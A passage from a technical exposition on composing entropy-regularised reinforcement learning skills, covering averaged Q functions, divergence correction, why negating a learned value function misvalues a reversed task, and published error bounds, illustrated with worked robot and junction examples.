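(V_A + V_B)/2 − (τ/2) D(π_A, π_B)

Now apply the soft Bellman equation for the average reward once, starting from Q_avg. The result is Q_avg minus the discounted average of (τ/2) D at the next state. Since D is never negative, this step can only lower the estimate. Repeating it lowers the estimate further until it settles at Q*, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, Haarnoja and colleagues assume that all later losses are as bad as they could be:

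C(s, a) = γ E[(τ/2) D(s′) + max over a′ of C(s′, a′)]

where D(s′) is the divergence between the two policies in state s′. This is an ordinary Bellman equation, with disagreement in place of reward. C is what an adversary could collect by steering the agent towards the states where its skills disagree most. (Haarnoja and colleagues set τ = 1 and leave out the factor of one half in the statement of their result, although their proof includes it. The published bound is therefore twice as large as it needs to be.)

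The conditions are much weaker than those for exact "or". The dynamics can be random, future rewards can be discounted, and the tasks' rewards can differ in any state.

With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the path formula gives the shortfall exactly, as τ/2 times the order-1/2 divergence between the two skills' probabilities for complete runs. For the undiscounted robot at τ = 0.5, starting in the hall, that divergence is 0.77, so the formula gives a shortfall of 0.19. This matches the difference between the average of the two skills' soft values, 0.14, and the true soft value for the average reward, −0.05.

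### When skills combine well

Two skills combine well if they favour the same actions, or if one favours no particular action where the other does. Haarnoja and colleagues add that deterministic policies are poorly suited to composition, since their divergence is infinite unless they are identical. However, the bound multiplies the divergence by τ, and this product stays finite even as τ falls and the divergence grows. Adamczyk and colleagues later proved a bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the loss at each state is the average of the two best values minus the best average value. In the robot's kitchen this is 0.90 − 0.71 = 0.19. Accumulated along the worst path, these losses allow a shortfall of 1.71 for the move from the hall to the kitchen, compared with an actual shortfall of 0.36.

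An accurate value estimate matters only if it leads to good behaviour, so Haarnoja and colleagues also bounded the regret. The value of following the composed policy is at least Q*(s, a) − R(s, a), where

R(s, a) = γ E[C(s′, a′) + R(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from the composed policy

They describe this bound as probably quite loose, and a simple example shows how loose it can be. An agent presses one of two buttons forever, with τ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Task A gives a reward of 2.2 for the left button and nothing for the right, and task B does the opposite. The two policies are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) at every step. C is 4.6 and the regret bound is 41, but the actual regret is zero. The average reward is 1.1 for either button, and the averaged Q function correctly gives them equal values. Both values are 4.6 too high, but adding the same amount to every action's value does not change the policy,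 so disagreement between the policies does harm when some actions lead to more of it than others.

Haarnoja and colleagues tested averaging on a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder across a table. Some skills pushed the cylinder to a given left–right position, with the other coordinate left free, and one pushed it to the bottom edge at any left–right position. Combining one skill of each kind is close to ideal for averaging, because each controls a coordinate that the other leaves free. The table gives the mean final distance from the target for their method, soft Q-learning, which learns entropy-regularised Q functions.

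| Target | Trained directly | Composed from two skills |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so composing seems to have done about as well as training. The arm's actions are continuous, so Haarnoja and colleagues still had to train a network to draw actions from the averaged Q function, but they reused old data and the training took very little time. Skills from a method with deterministic policies also combined well on this task, although the entropy-regularised bound does not cover them. Haarnoja and colleagues also combined the skills of stacking blocks and avoiding an obstacle on a real robot arm.

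### Blue and square

Van Niekerk and colleagues worked in the limit of zero temperature. In their video game, they averaged the Q functions for "collect a blue object" and "collect a square", and used the result to collect the only blue square.

Van Niekerk and colleagues describe the result as a good approximation, though not an optimal one. The averaged value function had visible local optima, which are places with higher value than their surroundings that are not the goal. In the sample runs, the agent behaved suboptimally near beige squares, though they call this behaviour sensible. They also compared returns with those of the true optimal policy for the blue square, again only in box plots. This is a stricter test than the one they used for "or".

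The trouble may come from stretches where the averaged value is flat. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, so the averaged value falls by 0.05 for every step of distance to the nearest blue object and by 0.05 for every step to the nearest square. If the agent walks from a beige square towards a blue circle, the two changes cancel, and small errors in the networks can decide which way it turns. The blue square affects the averaged value only when the agent is close enough for it to be the nearest blue object or the nearest square.

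Adamczyk and colleagues varied how common rewards were. In empty grids of 6 by 6 and 10 by 10 cells, they made two tasks, each with random rewards between 0 and 1 in a chosen number of cells, and averaged the tasks at τ = 0.2. Over 1,000 runs for each setting, the average of the two tasks' Q functions was closest to the averaged task's true Q function when few cells had rewards. It became a poor approximation at a certain higher density.

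### Learning the correction

Haarnoja and colleagues ended by asking whether someone could derive a correction for the averaged Q function. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, found one that is exact. For a new reward b r_A + (1 − b) r_B, with b between 0 and 1, the optimal Q function is

Q*(s, a) = b Q_A(s, a) + (1 − b) Q_B(s, a) − C_b(s, a)

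C_b(s, a) = −τγ E[log Σ π_A(a′)ᵇ π_B(a′)¹⁻ᵇ exp(−C_b(s′, a′)/τ)]

where the sum is over actions a′ in the next state. With b = 1/2, replacing C_b(s′, a′) inside the sum by its maximum gives the earlier bound. Hunt and colleagues keep the true value instead, so nothing is lost. The formula removes only the error from averaging the Q functions. The task is still the average reward and not the minimum.

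The drawback is that the agent has to learn C_b. Hunt and colleagues train a network that takes the state, the action and the weight b as inputs, and they need one such network for every pair of skills, so ten skills require 45 networks. The theorem extends to three or more skills at once, but the correction is then considerably harder to estimate. However, the agent can learn C_b from the data used to train the base skills, without any experience of the new task. It also never has to observe both tasks' rewards together, which the main alternatives require.

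To reduce computation, one version learns the correction only for b = 1/2 and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. Hunt and colleagues derive this factor by assuming that both policies are Gaussian with equal variance and that the correction does not depend on the action. They acknowledge that these assumptions are unjustified.

Hunt and colleagues compare the corrected method with plain averaging and with generalised policy improvement, which works out how well each existing policy would do on the new task and takes the higher figure for each action. In an 8 by 8 grid, averaging worked well for "go left" and "go up" but not for "go left" and "go right", because the agent failed to commit to either side. In a third pair of tasks, which they call "tricky", one corner held a separate reward of 1 for each task, and the opposite corner held a reward of 0.75 that counted for both. When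 the two tasks' rewards are averaged, each separate reward is worth 0.5 and the shared one is still worth 0.75, so the agent should go to the shared reward. Both base skills prefer the other corner, and so does their average. Only the corrected method was optimal on all three pairs, because it accounts for the disagreement between the base skills that the agent would meet in the corner with the separate rewards.

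The same pattern appeared in continuous versions of the tricky task. With a simulated point mass and a five-jointed arm, the corrected method reached the shared reward, while averaging and policy improvement mostly did not. With the ant, a simulated four-legged body, policy improvement also succeeded but averaging still failed. When the ant's two goals had no shared solution, averaging left it somewhere between them. The correction that needs less computation did almost as well as the full one, except on the point mass. Hunt and colleagues chose most of these tasks because they expected the older methods to fail, so the results show that these failures happen but not how often. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to other ways of combining rewards.

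### The minimum itself

For the true conjunction, whose reward is the smaller of the base rewards at every step, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that

Q_AND(s, a) ≤ min over k of Q_k(s, a)

with or without entropy regularisation, and for random dynamics as well. The reason is simple. The new reward never exceeds any of the old ones, so no policy can earn more on the new task than it would on each base task. A minimum never exceeds an average, so this is also a tighter ceiling on the true conjunction than Q_avg.

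The upper bound can still be far too high. For the robot's move from the hall to the kitchen, it is 0.62, while the true value is −0.10. A robot that acts on the minimum still shuttles between the kitchen and the garage, because in the kitchen the minimum is 0 for parking and 0.62 for moving to the garage.

The missing information is which goal each value refers to. A Q function records how well the agent can do, but not where it would end up. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe how the Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoids this by storing a separate value for each goal. Without discounting, the move from the hall to the kitchen would have these entries:

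| | Ending in the kitchen | Ending in the garage |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen skill | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Garage skill | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The agent takes the minimum for each goal separately before picking the best goal, which gives the correct value, −0.1. This makes "and" exact when the dynamics are deterministic, there is no discounting and the tasks differ only in their rewards at the goals.

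## Why reversing the reward does not reverse the value function

An agent that has learned to reach some outcome B may later need to avoid it. Reversing the task changes every reward r to −r, which also changes the sign of the total reward along any given path. However, negating the learned Q function and acting on −Q is not correct for the reversed task. Q measures the reward when the agent makes the best choices for reaching B from the next step onwards, rather than the reward along a fixed path, and those choices are not the best ones for avoiding B.

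### A maximum becomes a minimum

In ordinary reinforcement learning, V(s) is the maximum of Q(s, a) over the available actions. Changing the sign of both sides gives

−V(s) = min over a of (−Q(s, a))

The Bellman equation for the reversed task still has a maximum over next actions, because the agent still picks the best action under the reversed reward. Negating the original Q turns its maximum into a minimum, so −Q solves the reversed task only if all the actions in every later state are equally good.

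The same thing happens at positive temperature. Negating the soft Bellman equation gives

−V(s) = −τ log E[exp(Q(s, a)/τ)], with a drawn from π₀

which is a soft minimum of −Q. The reversed task needs a soft maximum. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, write both as a single expression, (1/α) log E[exp(αU)], where U is the utility of an option. It tends to the maximum of U as α goes to plus infinity, to the average as α goes to 0, and to the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. They use large positive values of α for the agent's own decisions, zero for chance events and large negative values for the decisions of an opponent. They also interpret a positive α as the number of random options the chooser can inspect before taking the best one, and a negative α as the number inspected before taking the worst. The soft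 value function has α = 1/τ. Putting a minus sign in front of it gives the reversed task an α of −1/τ, so at τ = 0.1 an agent that relies on −V expects something like the worst of ten options at every later step.

Another way to see the problem is to write each value as an optimum over policies. Let G be the total reward of a run in the original task, and let KL(π ‖ π₀) be the total divergence from the reference policy over the run. Without discounting,

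−V(s) = min over π of (E[−G] + τ KL(π ‖ π₀))

V_reversed(s) = max over π of (E[−G] − τ KL(π ‖ π₀))

Negating the reward function changes only the sign of the rewards, so the agent still maximises reward minus a penalty for leaving its default behaviour. Negating the value function also turns the maximum into a minimum and the penalty into a bonus.

### Planning for an opponent

Suppose an agent has learned to reach an exit called B. From the start, moving left leads to a junction with two exits, B and C, which the skill's reward function values at 1 and 0. Moving right leads to a third exit, D, worth 0.4. Moves have no cost, there is no discounting, and the reference policy chooses uniformly among the actions available. At τ = 1, the values of the two moves from the start are:

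| Move | Q for the skill | −Q | True value in the reversed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the junction | 0.620 | −0.620 | −0.380 |
| Right, to exit D | 0.400 | −0.400 | −0.400 |

According to −Q, right is clearly better. In fact left is slightly better, because an agent at the junction can usually leave by C.

The junction also shows where the two figures for "left" come from. An agent pursuing B takes exit B 73% of the time, so its average reward in the reversed task is −0.731. Negating the value function turns its KL penalty of 0.111 into a bonus, which gives −0.731 + 0.111 = −0.620. An agent avoiding B takes exit C 73% of the time, so its average reward is −0.269. Subtracting the same penalty of 0.111 gives −0.380.

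−Q(s, a) is the value of avoiding B if the agent chooses action a and someone pursuing B makes every later choice. The pursuer's KL penalty counts as a gain for the agent because their interests are exactly opposed. An agent that acts on −Q therefore plans each choice as if it were its last, even though it will choose again at the next step. If it reached the junction, it would correctly leave by C 73% of the time, but its decision at the start doesn't take this into account.

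*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) studies opponents of this kind in single-round games. The environment has a default strategy and incurs a KL penalty for departing from it in response to the agent. The sign of its inverse temperature determines whether it helps or harms the agent, and the size determines how strongly it reacts. One example is a two-armed slot machine that secretly places a reward behind one arm, choosing the first arm 40% of the time by default. If the agent pulls the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times, the paper's formula implies that an indifferent machine pays out on half the pulls and a friendly one, with an inverse temperature of 1, on 72%. An adversarial machine, at −1, pays out on 28%, and a "very adversarial" one, at −2, on 13%. The opponent implicit in −Q has an inverse temperature of −1/τ, which equals the adversarial machine's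 −1 at τ = 1 and is −10 at τ = 0.1.

### Where −V sits among linearly solvable problems

Although −V is the wrong value for the reversed task, it is the exact solution of another control problem. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, describe a family of problems with a parameter α that measures aversion to risk. (It is not the α of Ortega and Braun.) Every problem in the family becomes linear after exponentiation. With τ = 1 and costs q in place of rewards, the least cost v from a given state satisfies

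v = q + (1/(α − 1)) log E[exp((α − 1) v′)]

where v′ is the cost from the next state and the average is over the passive dynamics. For α = 1, the second term is the ordinary average of v′.

In the reversed task, the cost of a state is the reward r that the original skill earned there. Substituting q = r for three values of α gives:

| α | Equation | Meaning of −v | −v at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
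| 0 | v = r − log E[exp(−v′)] | True value of the reversed task | −0.380 |
| 1 | v = r + E[v′] | Value of the default behaviour in the reversed task | −0.500 |
| 2 | v = r + log E[exp(v′)] | Negated value of the skill, −V | −0.620 |

The equation for α = 2 is the soft Bellman equation of the original skill, so its solution is v = V. The true reversed task and the negated skill therefore belong to the same family, on opposite sides of the default behaviour.

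Dvijotham and Todorov also interpret each problem with positive α as a game. A controller proposes probabilities for the next state, and an adversary then picks the probabilities that actually apply, incurring a KL cost for departing from the proposal. The adversary's best choice is proportional to π₀ exp((α − 1)v′), which for α = 2 is π₀ exp(V), the policy of the original skill. The controller's best proposal is proportional to π₀ exp(−V), the policy of an agent that acts on the negated value function. At the junction, the controller proposes exit C with probability 73%, but the adversary takes exit B with probability 73%. Acting on −V is optimal for an agent that can only make proposals to an opponent. Dvijotham and Todorov observe that once α exceeds 1, the adversary dominates the game and the system moves towards higher costs.

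Setting α = 2 is extreme compared with the values tried in the experiment, where a point mass moved over two hills. Costs were lower near the peaks, and random disturbances could push the mass off. At α = 0 it spent about the same time on each hill. At α = 0.1 it stayed on the shorter but less steep hill, where a small push was less likely to send it down, and at α = −0.1 it spent more time on the taller one.

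They also prove that the optimal value at any α is the value of the passive dynamics, the agent's default behaviour, at a risk aversion of α − 1. So −V is a cautious evaluator's rating of that behaviour in the reversed task, while V_reversed is an optimistic evaluator's rating of it. Like the planners of Bhole and colleagues, the cautious evaluator assumes worse probabilities than the true ones and the optimistic evaluator assumes better ones, both with a KL penalty.

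This kind of caution can be sensible when it concerns noise in the world. In a deterministic world, however, the only randomness in the default behaviour is the agent's own choice of actions, so an agent that acts on −Q is being pessimistic about its own future decisions.

### The size of the gap

Where the path formula holds, it gives the exact difference between −V and V_reversed. One current example is a language model that writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receives a reward at the end. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so the dynamics are deterministic. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the formula for this case, averaging over all the ways the reference model might complete the text.

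Reversal turns a run's total reward G into −G and leaves the reference policy unchanged. The two values are therefore

V(s) = τ log E[exp(G/τ)]

V_reversed(s) = τ log E[exp(−G/τ)]

and adding them gives the gap:

V(s) + V_reversed(s) = τ log(E[exp(G/τ)] E[exp(−G/τ)])

Both averages are over runs that follow the reference policy from s, and both must be finite. An agent can estimate them from the same set of runs. If −V were the correct value function for the reversed reward, the gap would be zero.

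The value function of the reversed task cannot be computed from V alone. At τ = 1, the junction has a soft value of 0.620, the same as an exit with a certain reward of 0.620. When the reward is reversed, the exit is worth −0.620 but the junction is worth −0.380. A formula whose only input is the number Q(s, a) would return the same value for both, so a better correction than a minus sign needs extra information about the possible outcomes.

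The gap is never negative, because the agent can always follow its reference policy without penalty. That policy's expected total reward is E[G] in the original task and −E[G] in the reversed task. The optimal policy for each task does at least as well, so the two optimal values add up to at least zero. The gap is zero only if every run that the reference policy can produce has the same total reward. If the totals differ, the soft value in both tasks is strictly greater than the reference policy's expected total reward at any finite temperature, since *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) proves that the soft value rises strictly as the temperature falls.

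When the totals vary little compared with τ, expanding the logarithm gives

V(s) ≈ E[G] + Var(G)/(2τ)

V_reversed(s) ≈ −E[G] + Var(G)/(2τ)

where Var(G) is the variance of the total reward under the reference policy. The gap is then about Var(G)/τ. (Dvijotham and Todorov leave out the factor of one half in the corresponding approximation for their family.) At the junction, the variance is 0.25 and the exact gap at τ = 1 is 0.240.

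Negating V gives the variance term the wrong sign. The term is positive in the reversed task, because variety gives the agent something to choose from, but negative in −V, so the agent treats variety as a danger. Ortega and Legg found a related effect in an experiment with four slot-machine arms, in which the arms with lower average payouts also had more variable ones. As the environment became friendlier, the agent's best choice moved from the arm with the highest average to arms with more variable payouts, because a friendly environment can shift those payouts more easily.

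### An upper limit on the gap

A classical result, Kantorovich's inequality, gives a limit that depends only on the range of possible totals. If a random quantity X always lies between two positive numbers m and M, then

E[X] E[1/X] ≤ (m + M)²/(4mM)

*Jensen Inequality Is a Complement to Kantorovich Inequality* (Fujii and Nakamura, 2005) points out that the Kantorovich inequality follows from two elementary properties of averages, linearity and monotonicity. One short proof takes X between positive bounds m and M, so that (M − X)(X − m) is never negative. Dividing by X and rearranging gives X + mM/X ≤ m + M, and taking averages gives E[X] + mM E[1/X] ≤ m + M. The left side is at least 2√(mM E[X] E[1/X]), because the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Squaring then gives the inequality, E[X] E[1/X] ≤ (m + M)²/(4mM).

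Now let X = exp(G/τ), and let R be the difference between the largest and smallest total reward that the reference policy can produce from s. The right-hand side of the inequality becomes cosh²(R/2τ), where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Therefore

0 ≤ V(s) + V_reversed(s) ≤ 2τ log cosh(R/2τ)

The upper limit is always less than R and also less than R²/(4τ), the tighter bound at high temperatures. *The Best Possibility of the Bound for the Kantrovich Inequality* gives the exact condition for equality. Here, the reference policy must produce the best total half the time and the worst total the other half. The junction meets this condition, so its gap equals the limit at every temperature. At the start the range is also 1, but half of the default runs end at D, and the gap is only 0.126 at τ = 1.

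As τ goes to infinity, the gap shrinks to zero, but this is of little use because the penalty then keeps the agent close to its default policy whatever its task. As τ goes to 0, V tends to the best total the agent can reach and V_reversed tends to minus the worst, so the gap tends to R, the full range between the two totals. For an ordinary agent in a deterministic world, −V is therefore lower than V_reversed by R.

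*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly this happens. If a run lasts at most H steps and the reference policy gives every available action a probability of at least p, the soft value is within τH log(1/p) of the ordinary optimal value. This holds for both tasks, so the gap is at least R − 2τH log(1/p). At the start of the example, with R = 1, H = 2, p = 1/2 and τ = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.723 and the actual gap is 0.727.

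### What the agent does with the wrong values

Errors in the values harm the agent only if they change its actions. The next table compares the negated policy, which is proportional to π₀ exp(−Q/τ), with the optimal policy for the reversed task. The last column gives the negated policy's regret from the start state, including the KL penalty.

| Temperature τ | −Q for left | True value of left | Negated policy goes left | Optimal policy goes left | Regret |
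|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.931 | −0.069 | 0.5% | 96.5% | 0.330 |
| 0.5 | −0.717 | −0.283 | 34.7% | 55.8% | 0.045 |
| 1 | −0.620 | −0.380 | 44.5% | 50.5% | 0.007 |
| 5 | −0.525 | −0.475 | 49.4% | 49.6% | 0.0001 |

The value of moving right is −0.4 in every row, and −Q gives this value correctly. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy nearly always goes to the junction and then leaves by C, losing almost nothing. The negated policy nearly always goes to D and loses 0.4. It avoids the junction because B is available there, even though an agent at the junction could reject B with probability 99.995%.

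The regret follows from a lemma in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which credits the result to earlier work. For any policy, the value lost relative to the optimum equals τ times the KL divergence between the runs produced by that policy and those produced by the optimal policy. The two policies here agree at the junction, so only the first move contributes. At τ = 0.1, the first move's divergence is 3.30, so the regret is 0.330.

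At this temperature, the optimal policy has a value of −0.135, and the negated policy has a value of −0.465. The reference policy, which ignores the new task, has a value of −0.450. An agent that follows the negated policy therefore incurs a penalty for departing from the reference policy and ends up slightly worse off than if it had followed the reference policy.

At high temperatures the negated policy does almost no harm, partly because neither policy can move far from the default and partly because the true preference changes. Above a temperature of about 1.2, an agent at the junction is too random to avoid exit B reliably, so moving right is better. The negated policy prefers right at every temperature, so its preference is correct only in this range.

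Adding harmless exits helps little. If the junction has 100 exits and only B has any reward under the original skill, then at τ = 0.1 moving left is worth −0.001 in the reversed task, which is almost the best possible value. But −Q gives it a value of −0.540, lower than the −0.4 for moving right, so the negated policy goes left only 20% of the time, compared with 98% for the optimal policy. The junction would need 411 exits for −Q to be higher for left than for right, because a single rewarding exit dominates the average of exp(Q/τ). In the limit of zero temperature, no number of harmless exits would make −Q higher for left.

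### When B is always within reach

In the example, the agent too strongly avoids a place where B is possible. The same pessimism can also make an agent, such as the household robot, do what it should avoid. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for parking in the kitchen and 0 for moving or parking in the garage, with no discounting. The temperature is 0.1, and the reference policy is uniform over the moves and parking options in each place. The owner reverses the reward, so the robot should now park in the garage.

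When the robot is in the kitchen, it has three options:

| Option in the kitchen | −Q | True value | Negated policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | −1.000 | −1.000 | 18% | 0.004% |
| Move to the hall | −0.947 | −0.089 | 31% | 39% |
| Move to the garage | −0.896 | −0.044 | 51% | 61% |

Parking in the kitchen is the worst thing the robot can do, and −Q gives it the right value. But −Q rates moving to the hall or the garage as almost as bad, because it values each move as if the robot would try to park in the kitchen from the next step onwards. A robot with that goal would drive back from either room and park, so −Q gives little reason to leave the kitchen.

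Starting from the hall, a robot that follows the negated policy parks in the kitchen in about 16% of its runs, compared with 59% under the default and about one run in 15,000 under the optimal policy. The negated policy is better than the default, but it still fails too often for a robot asked to park in the garage.

The failure would be hard to notice from the robot's moves between rooms. In the hall, the negated policy enters the kitchen 45% of the time and the optimal policy 43%. The gap is about 0.86 in both places the robot can reach from the hall, so it largely cancels when the robot compares them. But parking ends the run and has no gap, so the gap does not cancel when the robot compares parking with moving.

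### Where −Q is exact

If an action ends the episode, its Q value is its expected reward, and its value in the reversed task is minus that reward. Negating Q therefore gives the exact value, even with discounting or random rewards. An agent whose every decision ends the episode can reverse a skill this way. This is true of the agent at the junction, which is why the negated and optimal policies agree there.

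This is true of the action values but not of the state value. At τ = 1, the Q values of the junction's two exits change from 1 and 0 to −1 and 0. Its state value changes from 0.620 to −0.380, because the agent can now choose C. The error enters when the agent takes a soft maximum over the exits, and it first affects a decision one step earlier. In a deterministic problem without discounting,

Q(s, a) + Q_reversed(s, a) = V(s′) + V_reversed(s′)

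where s′ is the state to which action a leads. The error in −Q for an action is exactly the gap at the next state.

Therefore, −Q is also exact for any action after which every possible run has the same total reward, such as entering a corridor with a single exit. The negated policy can be optimal even when the values are wrong, as long as all the actions in a given state have the same gap. If the right-hand exit in the example led instead to a second junction, with exits worth 0.9 and −0.1, the gap would be 0.240 on both sides at τ = 1. The difference between the two values of −Q would then be correct, and so would the policy.

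Such cases depend on the layout of the task, and the Q function alone is not enough to identify them. With discounting or random dynamics, the exact formula for the gap does not generally hold, and published results give bounds instead. The complement has an exact formula under suitable conditions, but that formula requires another learned function besides the skill itself.

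## Published error bounds for a reversed task

Adamczyk and colleagues give bounds on the reversed task that need neither deterministic dynamics nor undiscounted rewards. For any dynamics and any discount factor below 1, they prove that

−Q(s, a) ≤ Q_reversed(s, a) ≤ −Q(s, a) + C(s, a)

The negated skill therefore never overestimates what the agent can achieve in the reversed task, and underestimates it by at most C. The agent can get the lower bound from Q, which it already has, but for the upper bound it must separately compute C, which can be far larger than the actual error.

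### Three conditions on a change of reward

The result is one case of a more general theorem. Suppose the reward of a new task is f(r) for some function f, and the agent guesses that its value function is f(Q). Comparing this guess with the truth means moving f through every operation in the Bellman equation: adding the reward, discounting, averaging over next states and taking the soft maximum over actions. Adamczyk and colleagues list three conditions under which all of these steps err in the same direction:

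- f is convex (this matters only if the dynamics are random).
- f is sublinear, meaning that f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y) and f(γx) ≤ γf(x).
- Applying f after the soft maximum never gives more than applying it before: f(τ log E[exp(Q/τ)]) ≤ τ log E[exp(f(Q)/τ)].

Under these conditions, called the convex conditions, f(Q) is a lower bound. If f is concave and the other inequalities are also reversed, f(Q) is an upper bound, as it is for "and".

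Negation is the function f(x) = −x. It is linear, so it meets the first two conditions with equality, and random dynamics and discounting do no harm. Only the third condition needs a proof. Writing X for exp(Q/τ) turns it into

1/E[X] ≤ E[1/X]

which is Jensen's inequality for the convex function 1/x. At the junction with exits worth 1 and 0, for example, the two sides are 0.538 and 0.684 at τ = 1.

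The lower bound follows in two lines. Let V_f be the soft maximum of −Q, so that the third condition becomes V_f ≥ −V. Putting −Q into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the reversed task gives

−r(s, a) + γE[V_f(s′)] ≥ −r(s, a) − γE[V(s′)] = −Q(s, a)

One update can therefore only raise the estimate. Further updates can't lower it, and they converge to Q_reversed, so −Q is never above Q_reversed. The same proof works for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the third condition is max(−Q) ≥ −max Q.

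The printed results contain errors, so the direction of each inequality is worth checking before citing it. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the supplement attributes the negation result to the concave conditions, which would make −Q an upper bound. The inequality it displays is the convex one, however, and the stated result is correct. When every reward is multiplied by a positive constant k, kQ is an upper bound for k below 1 and a lower bound for k above 1, but the entropy-regularised table reverses these, including in the conference version by Adamczyk and colleagues. At the junction, where the soft value is 0.620, halving the rewards gives 0.281, less than half the original value, and doubling them gives 1.434, more than twice the original. The supporting inequalities for "and" and "or" also point the wrong way, though the bounds derived from them are right.

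The theorem also does not extend to every longer logical expression. Adamczyk and colleagues show that two functions meeting the convex conditions can be applied in sequence if the outer one never decreases. Negation is a decreasing function, so it can come first but not last. For "not (A or B)", the lower bound is the negative of the value function for "A or B". The base skills give only a lower bound on that value function, and negation turns this into an upper bound, so the agent has no lower bound that it can compute from A and B.

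### What C adds up

C is the optimal value function of an auxiliary task in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same dynamics and the reward

r_C(s, a) = f(r(s, a)) + γE[V_f(s′)] − f(Q(s, a))

For negation, the last term is +Q(s, a), which equals r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. The original reward cancels, leaving

r_C(s, a) = γE[V(s′) + V_f(s′)]

C(s, a) = r_C(s, a) + γE[max over a′ of C(s′, a′)]

The sum V + V_f measures the spread of the skill's action values in a state. It is zero if all the actions are equally good, and it tends to the largest Q minus the smallest as τ goes to 0. C is the most an agent could collect by seeking out the states where the skill's choice of action matters most. C resembles Haarnoja and colleagues' bound for averages, but uses the spread of one skill's values instead of the disagreement between two skills.

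Computing C exactly means solving another reinforcement learning problem of the same size as the reversed task, and an agent that can afford that could learn the reversed task instead. Adamczyk and colleagues therefore mention a simpler limit that needs only the largest value of r_C:

C(s, a) ≤ max r_C/(1 − γ)

The next table applies this to a reference policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability in the state with the widest spread. The last column is the full range of possible values when every reward lies between 0 and 1.

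| Discount factor | Temperature | Widest spread of Q | Limit on C | Range of possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1 | 85 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 100 |

In the second row, the upper bound is −Q + 85. The reversed rewards are never positive, so Q_reversed can't be above 0. The bound therefore adds information only where Q is greater than 85, where the skill already earns nearly the maximum reward at every step. The bound in the last row is much better, but it requires the skill's action values to be close together in every state, and one state with a wide spread raises the bound for the whole problem.

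Solving for C exactly may not help much. Suppose the household robot receives a reward of 1 for parking in the kitchen and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.99 and τ = 0. In the reversed task, it can avoid the kitchen space forever, so moving from the hall to the kitchen is worth 0. The skill's Q value for that move is 0.99, so the error in −Q is 0.99. The exact C, however, is 49.7. Most of this comes from the garage, where the skill's Q value is 0 for parking and 0.99 for driving back to the kitchen. In the auxiliary task, the agent can collect this difference again every time it returns to the garage.

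### Regret and inexact skills

Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the regret of acting on f(Q). For negation, the regret of the negated policy is at most D(s, a), where

D(s, a) = γE[max over b of (−Q(s′, b) + C(s′, b)) − V_f(s′) + D(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from the negated policy

At each step, D adds the difference between the next state's highest possible value and the negated skill's estimate of that value. C already accumulates errors over the future, and D accumulates C, so D can grow with the square of 1/(1 − γ). For the robot in the hall, D is about 4,900. No policy in this task can have a regret above 1, and the negated policy's regret is zero because, at zero temperature and with this discount factor, it never parks in the kitchen. The earlier robot that sometimes parked there had a positive temperature and no discounting. A large D is not evidence of bad behaviour, although a small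 D would guarantee good behaviour.

These bounds assume an exact Q. If every learned value is instead within ε of the true one, the bounds for negation become

−Q(s, a) − ε ≤ Q_reversed(s, a) ≤ −Q(s, a) + C(s, a) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

with Q and C now computed from the learned values. The lower bound is robust, since it moves by no more than the error in the skill. The upper bound is not. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it rises by 20.

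### Bounds from any estimate

A companion paper removes the need to learn C. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, start from any estimate of a value function, however poor. Let Δ(s, a) be the amount by which one Bellman update would change the estimate. The true optimal value then lies between

updated estimate + γ min Δ/(1 − γ)

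and

updated estimate + γ max Δ/(1 − γ)

where the minimum and maximum run over all states and actions. If no update ever changes the estimate, Δ is zero everywhere and the estimate is exact.

The negated skill can serve as the estimate for the reversed task. One update changes −Q to −r + γE[V_f(s′)], and the difference between the two is r_C, the same quantity as before. The bounds are therefore

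−Q + r_C + γ min r_C/(1 − γ) ≤ Q_reversed ≤ −Q + r_C + γ max r_C/(1 − γ)

Since r_C is never negative, the lower bound is at least as good as −Q. The improvement is often just r_C, because the minimum of r_C is zero whenever some action ends the episode or leads to a state where all actions are equally good. The upper bound lies between C and the simple limit on C.

The update is also useful in itself, because it lets the agent make the next choice before the opponent implicit in −Q takes over. In the undiscounted junction example, it changes the value of moving left at the start from −0.620 to the correct −0.380. Each further update gives the agent one more choice. But the largest error is only guaranteed to shrink by a factor of γ per update, so halving it can take 69 updates at γ = 0.99.

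For ordinary reinforcement learning, Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni use a different Δ, which subtracts the estimated state value instead of the estimated action value. They note that this version does not necessarily shrink to zero as the estimate improves. The table compares all the bounds for the robot's move from the hall to the kitchen, whose true value in the reversed task is 0.

| Source of the bounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
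|---|---|---|
| −Q, with the exact C | −0.99 | 48.76 |
| −Q, with the simple limit on C | −0.99 | 97.02 |
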